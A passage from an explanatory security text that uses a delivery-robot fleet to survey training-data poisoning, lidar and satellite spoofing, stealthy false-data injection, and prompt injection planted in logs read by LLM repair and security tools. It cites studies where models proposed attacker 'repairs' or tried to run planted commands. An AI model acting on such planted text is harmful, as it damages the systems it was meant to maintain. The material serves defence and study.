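In May 2025, five months before Souly and colleagues published, the NSA guidance recommended adding more clean training data when the poisoned samples were few, to "outnumber" them so that the model "forgets" them.

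This is poor advice for a backdoor of the kind Souly and colleagues tested. Their largest models had over 20 times as much clean data as the smaller ones and were no harder to poison. The proviso doesn't help, because 250 documents is already a small number. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats from generative AI, reports that the International AI Safety Report reached a similar conclusion, that bigger datasets do not necessarily dilute the risk.

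The guidance gave this advice under the heading of inaccurate information, though, and for errors that spread through a model's general behaviour, dilution does seem to work. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on different shares of corrupted text and compared each with a matched clean model. They measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, and found an approximate power law:

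Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

C and a are fitted numbers that changed with model size and training length. Since ε is the poisoned share, adding clean text reduces the damage, and the exponent a determines by how much. Halving the poisoned share cuts the damage to a quarter of its previous level if a = 2, but only to about 71% if a = 0.5.

Simple theory predicts a = 2, because a small shift away from the best parameters does very little harm. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare, extreme examples that carry useful information. In a simplified regression problem that they could solve exactly, the exponent was q/(q + 2) when the number of parameters grew in step with the data, and 2 − 2/q when data were plentiful. A larger q means that extreme examples are rarer. With q = 4, the exponents are about 0.67 and 1.5, so reducing the poisoned share tenfold would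 cut the damage to roughly a fifth when data are limited, or a thirtieth when they are plentiful. It is still a hypothesis that this carries over to real language models.

Neither this work nor that of Graf and colleagues repeats the 250-document experiment on a larger model. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They kept the poisoned share fixed, so their larger models were trained on more poisoned text, and the results can't show whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would have been enough.

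They do offer some evidence that the effect may not last. After ordinary instruction training on unpoisoned data, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. If that trend continued, large commercial models might lose most of such a bias before release, but they are so much larger that this is very uncertain. Graf and colleagues also found that having a program rewrite the training text removed gibberish-style poison but left about two thirds of the planted claims in place. The attack in the 72 main runs may therefore be easier to remove than a plausible false claim.

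The timing of clean data matters as well as the amount. Mixing more clean data into the same training run did little against the backdoor, but further training on clean data afterwards weakened it. The fleet's weekly restart from the pretrained weights removes the effects of bad fleet images. But if a backdoor came in with the web images, every restart restores it at full strength, and training on that week's 50,000 images has to weaken it again.

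### Attempts outside the laboratory

People are certainly trying to poison AI systems. Whether they have changed a trained model is much harder to establish.

Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, states its aim on its website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). It gives website owners hidden links to put in their pages, which lead AI companies' crawlers to a practically endless supply of computer code with deliberate errors. An unnamed source told *The Register* that the people behind the project work for major American AI companies. No effect on AI systems has been demonstrated. Landymore reported that it was unclear how many sites would take part or whether AI companies could simply filter the material out.

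The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. ExecutiveGov reports that a study from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* described a coordinated attempt by the network to make AI models reproduce Russian propaganda. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab later found popular chatbots citing the network's sites, so the material did reach users, which no one has shown for Poison Fountain. But many chatbots search the web while they write an answer, and can cite a page that was never in their training data. To show that training was responsible, researchers would need to get the same claims from a model with web search switched off, and preferably show that an earlier version did not make them.

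Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist's account of an experiment in which he spent 20 minutes creating a web page that falsely named him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. That is almost certainly too fast for anyone to have retrained a model, so despite the article's title, the chatbots must have found the page by searching rather than through training.

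The same doubt applies to a Reddit group devoted to poisoning, which had 46,000 followers by August 2026. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) credits such groups with getting DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that President Trump had died of rabies. An embarrassing search result does harm, but deleting the page behind it may correct it, whereas a poisoned model would keep making the claim after the page was gone.

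None of these campaigns targets anything like the delivery fleet, but the biggest AI companies may not be the easiest victims. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that they filter and review their data heavily, while hospitals, banks and government agencies often train on narrower datasets with fewer checks. The fleet's dataset is also narrow, with 50,000 images a week, all labelled by one contractor.

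## Tampering with sensors and live inputs

An attacker who tampers with a robot's live input acts while the robot is working, so the false reading can do harm without first getting through selection, labelling and training.

### From the physical signal to the model

Suppose a robot's lidar measures the distance to a bollard 10 metres away. It emits a laser pulse and times the echo. The light makes the trip twice, so the distance is

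D = c · t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time between pulse and echo, here about 67 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). The lidar repeats this in many directions, and the results form a *point cloud*, a three-dimensional set of dots. Software discards the unusable dots, and an object detector, a model that locates things such as people and vehicles, processes the rest.

An attacker can interfere at any stage:

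- *The scene.* Someone stands a mirror in front of the bollard, an approach that *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) applies to self-driving cars. The pulse bounces off in another direction, and the lidar may report empty space or an object in the wrong place.
- *The signal.* Someone fires a laser at the sensor. A pulse that arrives after 33 nanoseconds makes the bollard appear to be 5 metres away. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026), which proposes a protective lidar chip, notes that an ordinary lidar cannot distinguish such light from a real echo.
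- *The sensor's circuits.* *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) reports that deliberate electromagnetic interference can disturb a lidar's receiving circuit, monitoring sensors and beam-steering parts, even after strict compatibility testing.
- *Conversion and calibration.* An altered calibration file or clock attaches the wrong place or time to an accurate measurement.
- *Preprocessing.* Most lidars discard points that are very close, because such measurements are unreliable. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, describe an attack that moves a pedestrian's points into this zone, so that the lidar's own filter deletes them.
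- *The finished reading.* An intruder on the robot's computer replaces the numbers.

Encryption and digital signatures protect a reading only after the sensor has produced it. If a false pulse makes the lidar report 5 metres when the bollard is 10 metres away, the robot encrypts and signs "5 metres", and the signature passes the server's check. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) explain in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* that a sensor accepts the malicious signal because it arrives through the same physical channel as the legitimate one.

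To authenticate an echo, a lidar has to mark the light before sending it. Some newer models use *pulse fingerprinting*, in which they send pulses in pairs with a varying gap and accept only echoes with the right gap. A mark with more pulses would be harder to imitate, but eye safety limits the total laser power. Sato and colleagues calculate that splitting this power among N pulses cuts the lidar's range to roughly 1/√N of its single-pulse value, so four pulses would halve it.

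### How small changes add up

In an adversarial input, the attacker replaces the original input x with

x′ = x + d, where |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i

The features are the numbers in the input, such as pixel values, and ε is the most an attacker can change any one of them. Without this limit, an attacker could swap a picture of a kerb for a picture of pavement, and the model's changed answer would be correct.

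A linear model shows why tiny changes can be enough. Suppose the model multiplies 1,000 features by their weights, adds up the results and answers "kerb" if the score is above zero. Every weight is either +0.5 or −0.5. The attacker lowers each feature that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises each one that has a negative weight by 0.01. Every change then pushes the score in the same direction:

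1,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 5

A simple model might detect kerbs by adding up 1,000 pixel values, each weighted by 0.5 or −0.5, and reporting a kerb when the total is above zero. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 0.5 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 5. A kerb that scored 3 now scores −2, and the model no longer recognises it. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by 0.5 × 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.16. A model can therefore cope well with ordinary camera noise and still be open to attack.

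A sticker changes only a small part of the image but can change that part a lot, so it needs a different bound. Changing 50 of the 1,000 features by 0.2 each also shifts the score by 5.

Many real vision models are roughly linear for small changes, though not exactly. The attacker also has to find the worst direction. Someone who cannot inspect the fleet's model could design a pattern on a *surrogate*, a similar, publicly available model, and hope that it also works on the fleet's model. Printing, viewing angle and changing light then alter d before it reaches the camera, so a physical pattern has to work across many views and is usually much more visible than a change of 0.01.

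### What the attacker needs

| Attack | Distance | Equipment | Timing | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered sign or patch | As far as the camera can make it out; the attacker can leave | A printer | None | A similar vision model |
| Adding a chosen shape to a lidar's point cloud | 10 metres in earlier tests; up to 110 with automatic aiming | A laser, a light detector and, for moving targets, an aiming system | Within nanoseconds | The lidar's scan pattern |
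| Removing an object from a point cloud | Same | A laser and usually an aiming system | None for the basic attack | The lidar's wavelength |
| False satellite position | Within range of the transmitter | A radio transmitter | Has to imitate the satellites' timing | The public signal format and the robot's rough position |
| Sound aimed at a motion sensor | Usually close | A loudspeaker | None to disrupt it; careful control to steer the reading | The frequency at which the sensor's parts vibrate |
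| Electromagnetic interference | Usually close, depending on power and shielding | A transmitter and an antenna | Depends on the circuit | Which circuits respond |

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the travel times of signals from several satellites. These signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them with imitations. A timing shift of 100 nanoseconds changes the measured distance to a satellite by about 30 metres. *SoK*, a 2022 review of sensor spoofing against robotic vehicles, describes satellite spoofing as more mature than the other kinds. One transmitter may also affect every robot within range, whereas a laser has to hit a particular sensor.

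Some motion sensors measure turning or acceleration through tiny moving parts. Sound at the right frequency can shake those parts and make the sensor report movement that never happened.

The requirements roughly match the attackers already profiled. The passer-by with £20 could use a printed pattern, but only the competitor could afford a laser that tracks a moving robot. Equipment is still a poor way to group the threats. According to the same review, a laser, a specially shaped object and a carefully placed ordinary one can all produce the same false points. If the company secured its robots only against lasers, the competitor could try a cardboard shape instead.

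### Early demonstrations

In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues published RP2, a method for designing stickers that make an object detector miss a stop sign. In tests comparable with later work, the stickers succeeded 63.5% of the time against the model they were designed for, but only 18.9% against another. *Rogue Signs* (2018) altered logos and adverts so that a recognition system classified them as traffic signs, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against one commercial car system in real driving.

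Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, combined lidar spoofing with an adversarial pattern. They attacked the Velodyne VLP-16, an early lidar that fires in a fixed sequence, so an attacker can predict its next pulse. They could add only about 60 false points, while a real car just ahead would produce about 2,000, and it was hard to fool the object detector with so few. They therefore searched for an arrangement of points that would still register as an obstacle after the processing steps in Baidu's Apollo driving software, and got Apollo to report one 2 to 8 metres ahead. The experiment did not involve a car driving itself.

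### Newer lidars

Nearly all the injection studies that followed also used the VLP-16. Sato and colleagues compared nine lidar models and found that the VLP-16 was not representative. With better equipment, they could add more than 6,000 points to its output, enough to draw a whole car without exploiting any weakness in the detector. But of the seven models for which they report injection measurements, the VLP-16 was the only one on which they could draw a chosen shape. The newer lidars either fire at random intervals or fingerprint their pulses, so an attacker cannot synchronise with them. Another early model fires two pulses at once, which makes the false points appear in pairs.

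Removing an object turned out to be easier because the attacker doesn't need to synchronise with the lidar. If the attacker fires pulses faster than the lidar does, almost every measurement picks up some false light. Each affected point then appears at a random distance, and the object's shape disappears. In one outdoor test, this hid five real cars from an Apollo detector for more than 10 seconds.

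The researchers then simulated a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 40 km/h. When the attack began at least 18 metres away, the car crashed in all ten trials with each of three lidars. It never crashed with the fingerprinted Hesai XT32. The attack affected only 28 points on an Ouster lidar because the researchers had no laser of the right wavelength. A better-equipped attacker might obtain one, so this low result is weak evidence that the lidar is secure.

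The detector's training data also made a big difference. Versions of the same detector trained on the Lyft and nuScenes datasets could recognise a car from as few as 10 points, so real cars were hard to hide from them, but they accepted false cars 90% and 100% of the time on average. Versions trained on data from Waymo and Apollo accepted false cars 16% and 10% of the time, but real cars were easier to hide from them. Training the delivery company's robots to miss fewer pedestrians may also make them easier to stop with a phantom.

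*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the attack on a private road. An infrared camera and a motor kept the laser on a car approaching at up to 60 km/h from 110 metres away, while a pedestrian stood beside the lane. On a newer lidar without fingerprinting, the attack hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is its braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian every time at 20 to 30 metres, so this is strong evidence that the attack caused the misses at that range.

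In the laboratory, a new version of the attack used the XT32's scan timing to remove 96% of the lidar's points in the target area, so the protection seen in the earlier simulation no longer held. The road results, from a different fingerprinted lidar, are less clear. The attack succeeded 100% of the time beyond 40 metres at 60 km/h but only 50% of the time at 20 to 30 metres. Without any attack, the detector found the pedestrian 49% of the time at 20 to 30 metres, so if success means that the detector reported nobody, the attack made almost no difference at that distance.

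A person drove the car in all the high-speed tests. To test self-driving software, the team used a small vehicle running Autoware.ai, an open-source system, with a first-generation lidar. The vehicle normally stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car, but under attack it drove into the inflatable car at no more than 5 km/h. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a nonexistent wall and remained stopped throughout the attack.

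Those speeds seriously limit what can be concluded about motorway driving. They matter much less for the fleet, because a pavement robot might travel at about 5 km/h, roughly walking pace.

### Traffic signs and production cars

The gap between laboratory and road results is wider for sticker attacks. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested RP2 and two later hiding attacks on four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. They designed each attack on two surrogate models and tried it on stop signs or 25 mph signs, depending on which each car could recognise. They ran each of the 30 resulting combinations three times at 5 mph on a rooftop car park in sunny weather.

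Only two combinations worked, each in all three runs, for a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, which still recognised the speed limit signs. One of the three attacks had previously worked on an unnamed commercial vehicle but failed on all four cars here.

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is a major reason. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. An attack that hides a sign from a car with this kind of memory has to work at every moment when the car might otherwise detect it, whereas an attack that creates a false sign has to work only once.

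Suppose there are ten such moments, all independent. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at any one moment succeeds at all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An attack that makes a false sign appear only 10% of the time at any one moment succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. When the researchers recalculated published results to allow for memory, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from about 50% to 90% down to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

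Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six versions of the attack and the car that twice missed a stop sign had it. Differences between the surrogates and the cars' own models probably matter too. The team tested only attacks that hide signs on the cars, so the finding that false signs are easier to create is a mathematical result they did not measure on the road.

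If the delivery company's robots remember a kerb once they have detected it, a sticker has to prevent detection from the moment the kerb comes into view. But a robot that remembers every detection may also keep avoiding an obstacle that it detected falsely for half a second.

### Attacks on position, and defences from 2026

Recent lidar research has moved from attacks on object detection to attacks on the robot's estimate of its own position. Many robots find their position by matching each new lidar scan against a map they build as they move, a method known as SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping). *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports position errors of at least 4.2 metres in real-world tests of three popular SLAM algorithms. An error that large could easily put a robot's estimated position on the wrong side of a kerb. The paper is unusually relevant to the fleet because its targets included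 a lidar-equipped robot on a long journey.

That attack looked for places where scan matching was especially vulnerable. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) reports strong results whatever the shape of the surroundings, but the attacker has to know the lidar's scan pattern. According to the paper, this attack would probably be less effective against lidars with random timing or pulse signatures. The paper also proposes a defence that suppressed sudden position errors, although the right settings were hard to choose for a route not studied beforehand.

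Other work tries to protect the measurement itself. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) uses the full waveform, the record of returning light before the lidar reduces it to points, because a jammed point cloud is close to random noise and has too little structure left to recover the scene. This is consistent with Sato and colleagues' view that software could easily notice the random scatter of a removal attack, since a robot might detect the jamming and still be unable to identify what is in front of it.

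The October 2026 chip is a more direct defence. It chooses random parameters for every shot and is meant to measure distance using only echoes of its own laser. It is designed for an attacker who may know how the defence works but cannot predict those parameters. Even if it worked perfectly, it would not stop the mirror attack, because the light returning from a mirror comes from the lidar's own laser.

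### When several sensors help

*Sensor fusion* combines readings from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings. It can expose an attack when the sensors measure different physical signals and the attacker controls only one of them. For example, an attacker's laser pulses might erase a pedestrian from the lidar point cloud while the camera still shows one. If a vehicle's satellite receiver reports a jump of 40 metres in a second but the wheels have turned only enough for one metre, at least one of the readings is wrong.

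The robot still needs a rule for when the camera and lidar disagree. If it stops whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker has to mislead both to cause a collision but only one to strand the robot. If it stops only when both report an obstacle, the reverse is true. The first rule is probably better for a slow robot on a pavement, though it makes nuisance attacks easy.

Sato and colleagues consider fusion helpful but far from sufficient. They argue that highly automated cars depend heavily on lidar, and that researchers have also found attacks on cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors. Their crash with the inflatable car is weak evidence that fusion is insufficient, because the detector they tested relied on lidar alone. They make a stronger case that adding more lidars may not help. Lidars can interfere with one another, so designers tend to give each one its own area to scan,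 and a second lidar may never measure the object that the first one missed.

Even different kinds of sensor can fail together. Suppose an attack misleads the camera in 10% of encounters and the lidar in 10%. Both would fail in 1% of encounters if the failures were independent, but could fail together in as many as 10% if the same object caused both. A mirror, for example, can show the camera an empty pavement while deflecting the lidar's pulses. An incorrect calibration angle can also make two sensors agree on the wrong position.

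Tampering with a sensor's clock can cause a similar problem. If the camera gets its time from satellites and the lidar uses its own clock, a false satellite signal can make the robot compare readings from different moments. At 5 km/h, a half-second error misaligns the readings by about 0.7 metres.

Slow changes are harder to catch than sudden ones, both here and in consistency checks on networks of meters. Suppose the robot allows satellite and wheel measurements to differ by up to 10 centimetres each second. An attacker who adds 5 centimetres a second passes every check and moves the robot's estimated position by 3 metres in a minute. Comparing total distances over the minute would reveal the difference, provided the wheel count was accurate to within a metre or so.

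### The fleet's entries

The company can now add live inputs to its threat model. Each entry lists the attack route, the trust assumption that fails, the evidence that might contradict the false reading, and a case where that evidence would also fail.

| Threat | Trust assumption | Evidence that might contradict it | When that evidence also fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patterned board or sticker makes the vision model misread a bollard or kerb | An object's appearance shows what it is | The object's shape in the lidar's point cloud | The object has a misleading shape too |
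| A laser adds or removes objects in the point cloud | Light that reaches the lidar is its own echo | The camera image; random scatter in the point cloud | The camera faces glare or darkness, or the software gives the lidar priority |
| A mirror hides an obstacle | Light travels straight to an object and back | An earlier map; a view from another angle | The robot has no earlier map of that spot |
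| A transmitter supplies a false satellite position and time | The signals come from satellites | Wheel turns; lidar position; the server's arrival time | The position changes slowly, or the robot corrects its other estimates to match the satellites |
| A laser shifts the robot's lidar-based position | The scanned surfaces are really there | Satellite position; wheel turns | Tall buildings block the satellite signals and the wheels slip |
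| Sound or electromagnetic interference produces false motion or distance readings | A circuit's output reflects what the sensor measures | Camera images; wheel turns | The interference reaches several circuits at once |

The satellite entry also belongs in the telemetry model, because a false clock can match motor readings to the wrong repairs. The first entry should also refer to the labelling process, because an image of the patterned board may reach the contractor later that week.

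An engineer can fill in several missing details without staging an attack. The lidar entries depend on the exact model and whether it uses random pulse timing or pulse fingerprinting. The sticker entry depends on how long the robots keep an object in memory. The satellite entry depends on which software settings control how much weight the robot gives its satellite receiver relative to its wheel measurements, and on who can change those settings.

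## Tampering with telemetry

A labeller looks at every fleet image before the vision model is trained on it, but hardly anyone looks at the telemetry. If each of the 200 robots works ten hours a day and reports every second, the company receives 7.2 million sets of motor readings a day. Its server averages these readings over each minute, and the company uses the averages both to run the fault model and to train it. One false series of readings can therefore hide a failing motor this week and distort the model's training next month.

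### Four routes

| Route | What the attacker needs | Example from the fleet | What a signature proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compromised device | Control of a robot's computer | A robot reports 60 degrees while its motor runs at 90 | That the robot sent the reading, which is still false |
| A forged sender | A stolen key, or a server that accepts unsigned reports | A laptop sends readings as robot 117 | Nothing, once somebody has copied the key |
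| Suppressed or delayed reports | A way to block or hold back messages | The readings from just before a breakdown never arrive | Nothing about a missing report; a late one still has a valid signature |
| Outside text copied into a log | Any input that the system records | Someone gives a wireless network an odd name, and passing robots log it | That the robot logged the text |

Replacing the key deals with a forged sender, but not with a compromised robot, because the new key goes to the same compromised computer.

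*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that chooses software libraries by how often each has run successfully. An attacker reports false failures for the secure libraries and false successes for a malicious one, so the assistant starts recommending it to other users. The paper suggests comparing the events that clients sent with those that arrived, looking for one source that accounts for most of the failures, and auditing changes to the rules that define success. For the fleet, the first check would expose messages lost or altered on the way, but a compromised robot can supply a false count to match its false readings. The second check is weak against an attacker who holds several robots' keys and spreads the false reports among them.

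Missing readings can do as much damage as false ones. Suppose a motor runs at 60 degrees for 50 seconds and at 120 degrees for ten, averaging 70 for the minute. If the ten hot readings go missing, the server averages the other 50 and stores 60. That figure looks normal unless the server also stores the number of readings used to calculate it. If hot readings go missing before many breakdowns, the fault model learns that motors fail without warning. Poor mobile reception could also cause these gaps, so a gap is only weak evidence of an attack.

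Delayed readings can be harder to spot afterwards than missing ones, because the history looks complete once they arrive. If an attacker holds back a robot's readings for 20 minutes, the overheating alarm may come after the motor has failed. Only the server's own arrival times show that the warning came too late to use.

Defences against suppression usually rely on a second source of information. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explicitly assumes that an attacker cannot silence every channel at once and that at least one trustworthy path remains. The delivery company should check whether this is true of its robots. If a robot sends its motor readings, position and error log through one computer and one mobile connection, an attacker who controls either can silence all three.

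### False readings that agree with one another

One way to catch a false reading is to compare it with related readings, as electricity grid operators have done for decades. *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed how an attacker could evade this check.

A grid's control centre estimates the state of the network from meter readings. In the simplest model,

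z = Hx + e

where x holds the n unknown quantities, z holds the m meter readings and e holds the measurement errors. The matrix H converts the unknown quantities into the readings that perfect meters would give. Because there are more meters than unknowns, the readings overlap, and software looks for the values of x that fit them best:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W is a diagonal matrix that gives accurate meters more weight. The software then calculates the residual, which is the gap between the actual readings and those that the best fit predicts, and raises an alarm if its length exceeds a threshold τ:

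‖z − Hx̂‖ > τ

Now suppose that an attacker adds false data a to the readings and chooses a = Hc, where c is any set of errors the attacker would like to cause. The new best fit is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWH is the identity matrix, which leaves c as it was. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate has moved by exactly c, but the residual is unchanged, so the false readings pass the check if the genuine ones did. They are consistent with one another because they are what the meters would have shown, errors included, if the true state had differed by c.

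As a small example, a robot has two drive motors that draw x₁ and x₂ amps. Each motor has its own meter, and a third meter measures the line that supplies both, so the meters should read x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂. The true currents are 3 and 2 amps, and for simplicity the meters are perfect and equally weighted.

| Readings | What changed | Best fit | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 5) | Nothing | (3, 2) | 0 |
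| (4, 2, 5) | First meter only | (3.67, 1.67) | 0.58 |
| (4, 2, 6) | First and third meters | (4, 2) | 0 |
| (4, 1, 5) | First and second meters | (4, 1) | 0 |

In the second row, the individual readings add up to 6 amps but the supply meter reads 5. The best fit spreads the difference evenly, leaving an error of one third of an amp on each meter, so the residual has length √(3 × (1/3)²), or about 0.58. If real meters had a typical error of 0.1 amps and the company accepted a 5% false alarm rate, the threshold would be about 0.2, so this change would set off the alarm. The third row is the attack with c = (1, 0), which makes the software overestimate the first motor's current by 1 amp without setting off the alarm.

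### What the attacker has to know and control

The attacker needs H and write access to enough meters. Liu and colleagues (2011) prove in a longer version of the paper that an attack always exists if the attacker controls more than m − n meters. In the robot example, m − n is 1, so any two of the three meters are enough.

In a large network, an attacker can often succeed by changing fewer readings, because each unknown quantity affects only a few meters. On a standard test grid with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues could usually introduce a chosen error into one quantity by changing only 10 readings. They still consider the attack hard to carry out. H depends on how the grid is connected, which changes often with maintenance and breakdowns, and the full details are normally available only in control centres. Many of the meters are in guarded substations. Experienced staff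 might also notice that the resulting picture of the grid makes no sense.

*Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) similarly notes that the attack generally requires close coordination across several meters, although the structure of the measurement matrix H sometimes reduces the number needed.

An attacker's need to know H protects a grid less than it first seemed to. *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) describes attackers who try to learn the system's parameters from its measurements. An attacker who can read a grid's telemetry for long enough may therefore not have to break into the control centre to get the grid's plans.

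Another objection, noted in the 2014 review *Vulnerabilities of Smart Grid State Estimation against False Data Injection Attack*, was that the 2009 result covered only a simplified, linear model of the grid. The same reasoning applies to a more realistic model, in which the readings are z = h(x) + e and h is a nonlinear function. If an attacker adds h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂) to the readings, x̂ + c fits the altered readings exactly as well as x̂ fitted the genuine ones.

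Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, tested an attack on a nonlinear grid by someone without its detailed plans. They trained a neural network on past readings, built the general form of the power equations into it, and used it to produce false readings that obeyed those equations. On six simulated grids, the false readings passed the standard check at least as often as genuine readings should. In one set of tests, making the changes up to 30 times as large lowered the share that passed only from 97.0% to 92.4%. A detector that had learned from data what normal readings look like did slightly worse, passing between 94.6% and 98.4% of the false readings.

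These results come from simulations in which the attacker had a supply of past readings. The attack succeeded less often when the attacker had fewer past readings or controlled fewer meters, and its success dropped sharply below a certain number of meters. Intruders have reached real industrial equipment. Xiao and Weng mention Stuxnet, which the press reported in 2010 as a weapon against Iran, and Triton, malware that attacked industrial safety systems. Neither targeted a grid's state estimation, so they are evidence that outsiders can get in, but not that anyone has used this attack.

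Several defences followed the 2009 paper. One is to secure a chosen set of meters so that the attacker cannot change them. In the robot example, securing one meter is not enough, because if only the first is secured, the attacker can report (3, 3, 6) and still pass. Securing any two works, because a change to the third alone always leaves a residual. More generally, the secured meters alone must be enough to work out every unknown quantity, which could be expensive in a large grid.

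Another defence is to check whether each reading is likely. If the first motor has never drawn more than 3.5 amps on level ground, a reading of 4 amps is suspicious even when all the meters agree. Comparing each reading with the previous ones may also expose a sudden jump, but not a change that builds up over weeks.

### Text that outsiders write into logs

Telemetry includes logs as well as measurements, and logs often contain text written by other people. A website may log the address a visitor requested when it cannot find the page, and a login system may log whatever name somebody typed in a failed attempt. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) observes that a provider that records such text faithfully, as it should, passes the attacker's words to every later reader of the log. Those words don't affect a program that only counts errors, but a language model reading the log to diagnose a fault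 may act on them.

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested telemetry tampering on tools that use language models to investigate and repair faults in computer systems. The simulated attacker was an ordinary visitor with no password or inside knowledge. The visitor made requests that caused errors and put the attacker's text into the logs. That text gave a plausible but false explanation of the errors and suggested a harmful "repair", such as going back to an old version of a program with known security holes.

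Pasquini and colleagues ran two such tools with two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on three test applications, and tried to get them to propose three kinds of harmful repair. They tested each of the 36 combinations five times, and the tools proposed the attacker's repair in 90% of the 180 trials. The rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1, the more capable model. The attack had its lowest success rate, 82%, on an application that recorded only the web addresses visitors requested, in a coded form that garbled the text.

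A plausible explanation seems to have worked better than a forceful command. When the researchers replaced the false explanation with ten well-known prompt injections, which openly tell a model to abandon its task, none succeeded, and the tool often reported an attack. The researchers counted the repairs the tool proposed and used another language model to judge whether each one matched the attacker's aim. They checked 20 of those judgements by hand and found no mistakes. An engineer who had to approve each repair might have rejected some, though the attackers designed them to look routine.

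In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) found much larger differences between models. He placed harmful commands in realistic cloud logs and gave eight models tools for running commands. The test program intercepted the commands they tried to run. Llama 3.3 70B tried to run the planted command word for word in 86.2% of 160 trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to run a different dangerous command in 19.4% of the trials, compared with none of its 50 trials with harmless logs. Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 planted texts and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same texts outside a log.

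Telling the models only to report problems, not repair them, cut the rate at which they tried to run the planted command to below 2% for every model except Llama, which still tried in 30% of trials. Shah wrote the planted texts himself and allowed the models to run almost any command, so his figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical risk. They do suggest that the choice of model is a poor substitute for limits on what the tool can do, since a tool that cannot change the system cannot carry out its own bad advice.

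A misleading report can also do harm by itself. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to classify, summarise and recommend responses to artificial security logs. Attacks that planted text in the logs succeeded 26.6% of the time on average without defences, and 11.8% with the strongest defence. Summarising was the most vulnerable task. Without defences, planted text that imitated the end of the log followed by a harmless verdict corrupted 96% of summaries. These summaries rarely called the attack recorded in the log harmless explicitly, but mostly left it out or played it down, which someone reading only the summary would have trouble noticing. The study tested only one small model, so the exact rates are unlikely to carry over to others.

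Pasquini and colleagues' defence removes the outside text before the model reads the log. During setup, a program sends a distinctive marker through every system input it can find and records where the marker appears in the telemetry. From then on, the defence replaces whatever appears in those places with a neutral label such as "User#12". The same user always gets the same label, so the model can still detect that one account caused 50 errors. Staff can still read the original log. When the researchers repeated their attacks with the defence in place, none succeeded.

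The repeated attacks were not designed to beat the defence, and the defence does not cover inputs that the setup missed or log entries with no regular structure. It also depends on the outside text being of little use. That is probably true when a server has run out of memory, but for a security analyst, the address that an intruder typed may be the main evidence of the break-in. Pandey and Bhujang's milder approach, which deleted only suspicious phrases, kept more of that evidence but still let 13.2% of attacks through.

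### Malware samples that companies share

Antivirus companies face a similar problem on a larger scale. Programs send suspicious files to shared services such as VirusTotal, where many companies' products classify them, and those classifications can become training labels. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) assumes that an attacker can submit files but cannot choose their labels. The attacker therefore plants a hidden pattern in harmless files, which get correct labels and enter the companies' training sets.

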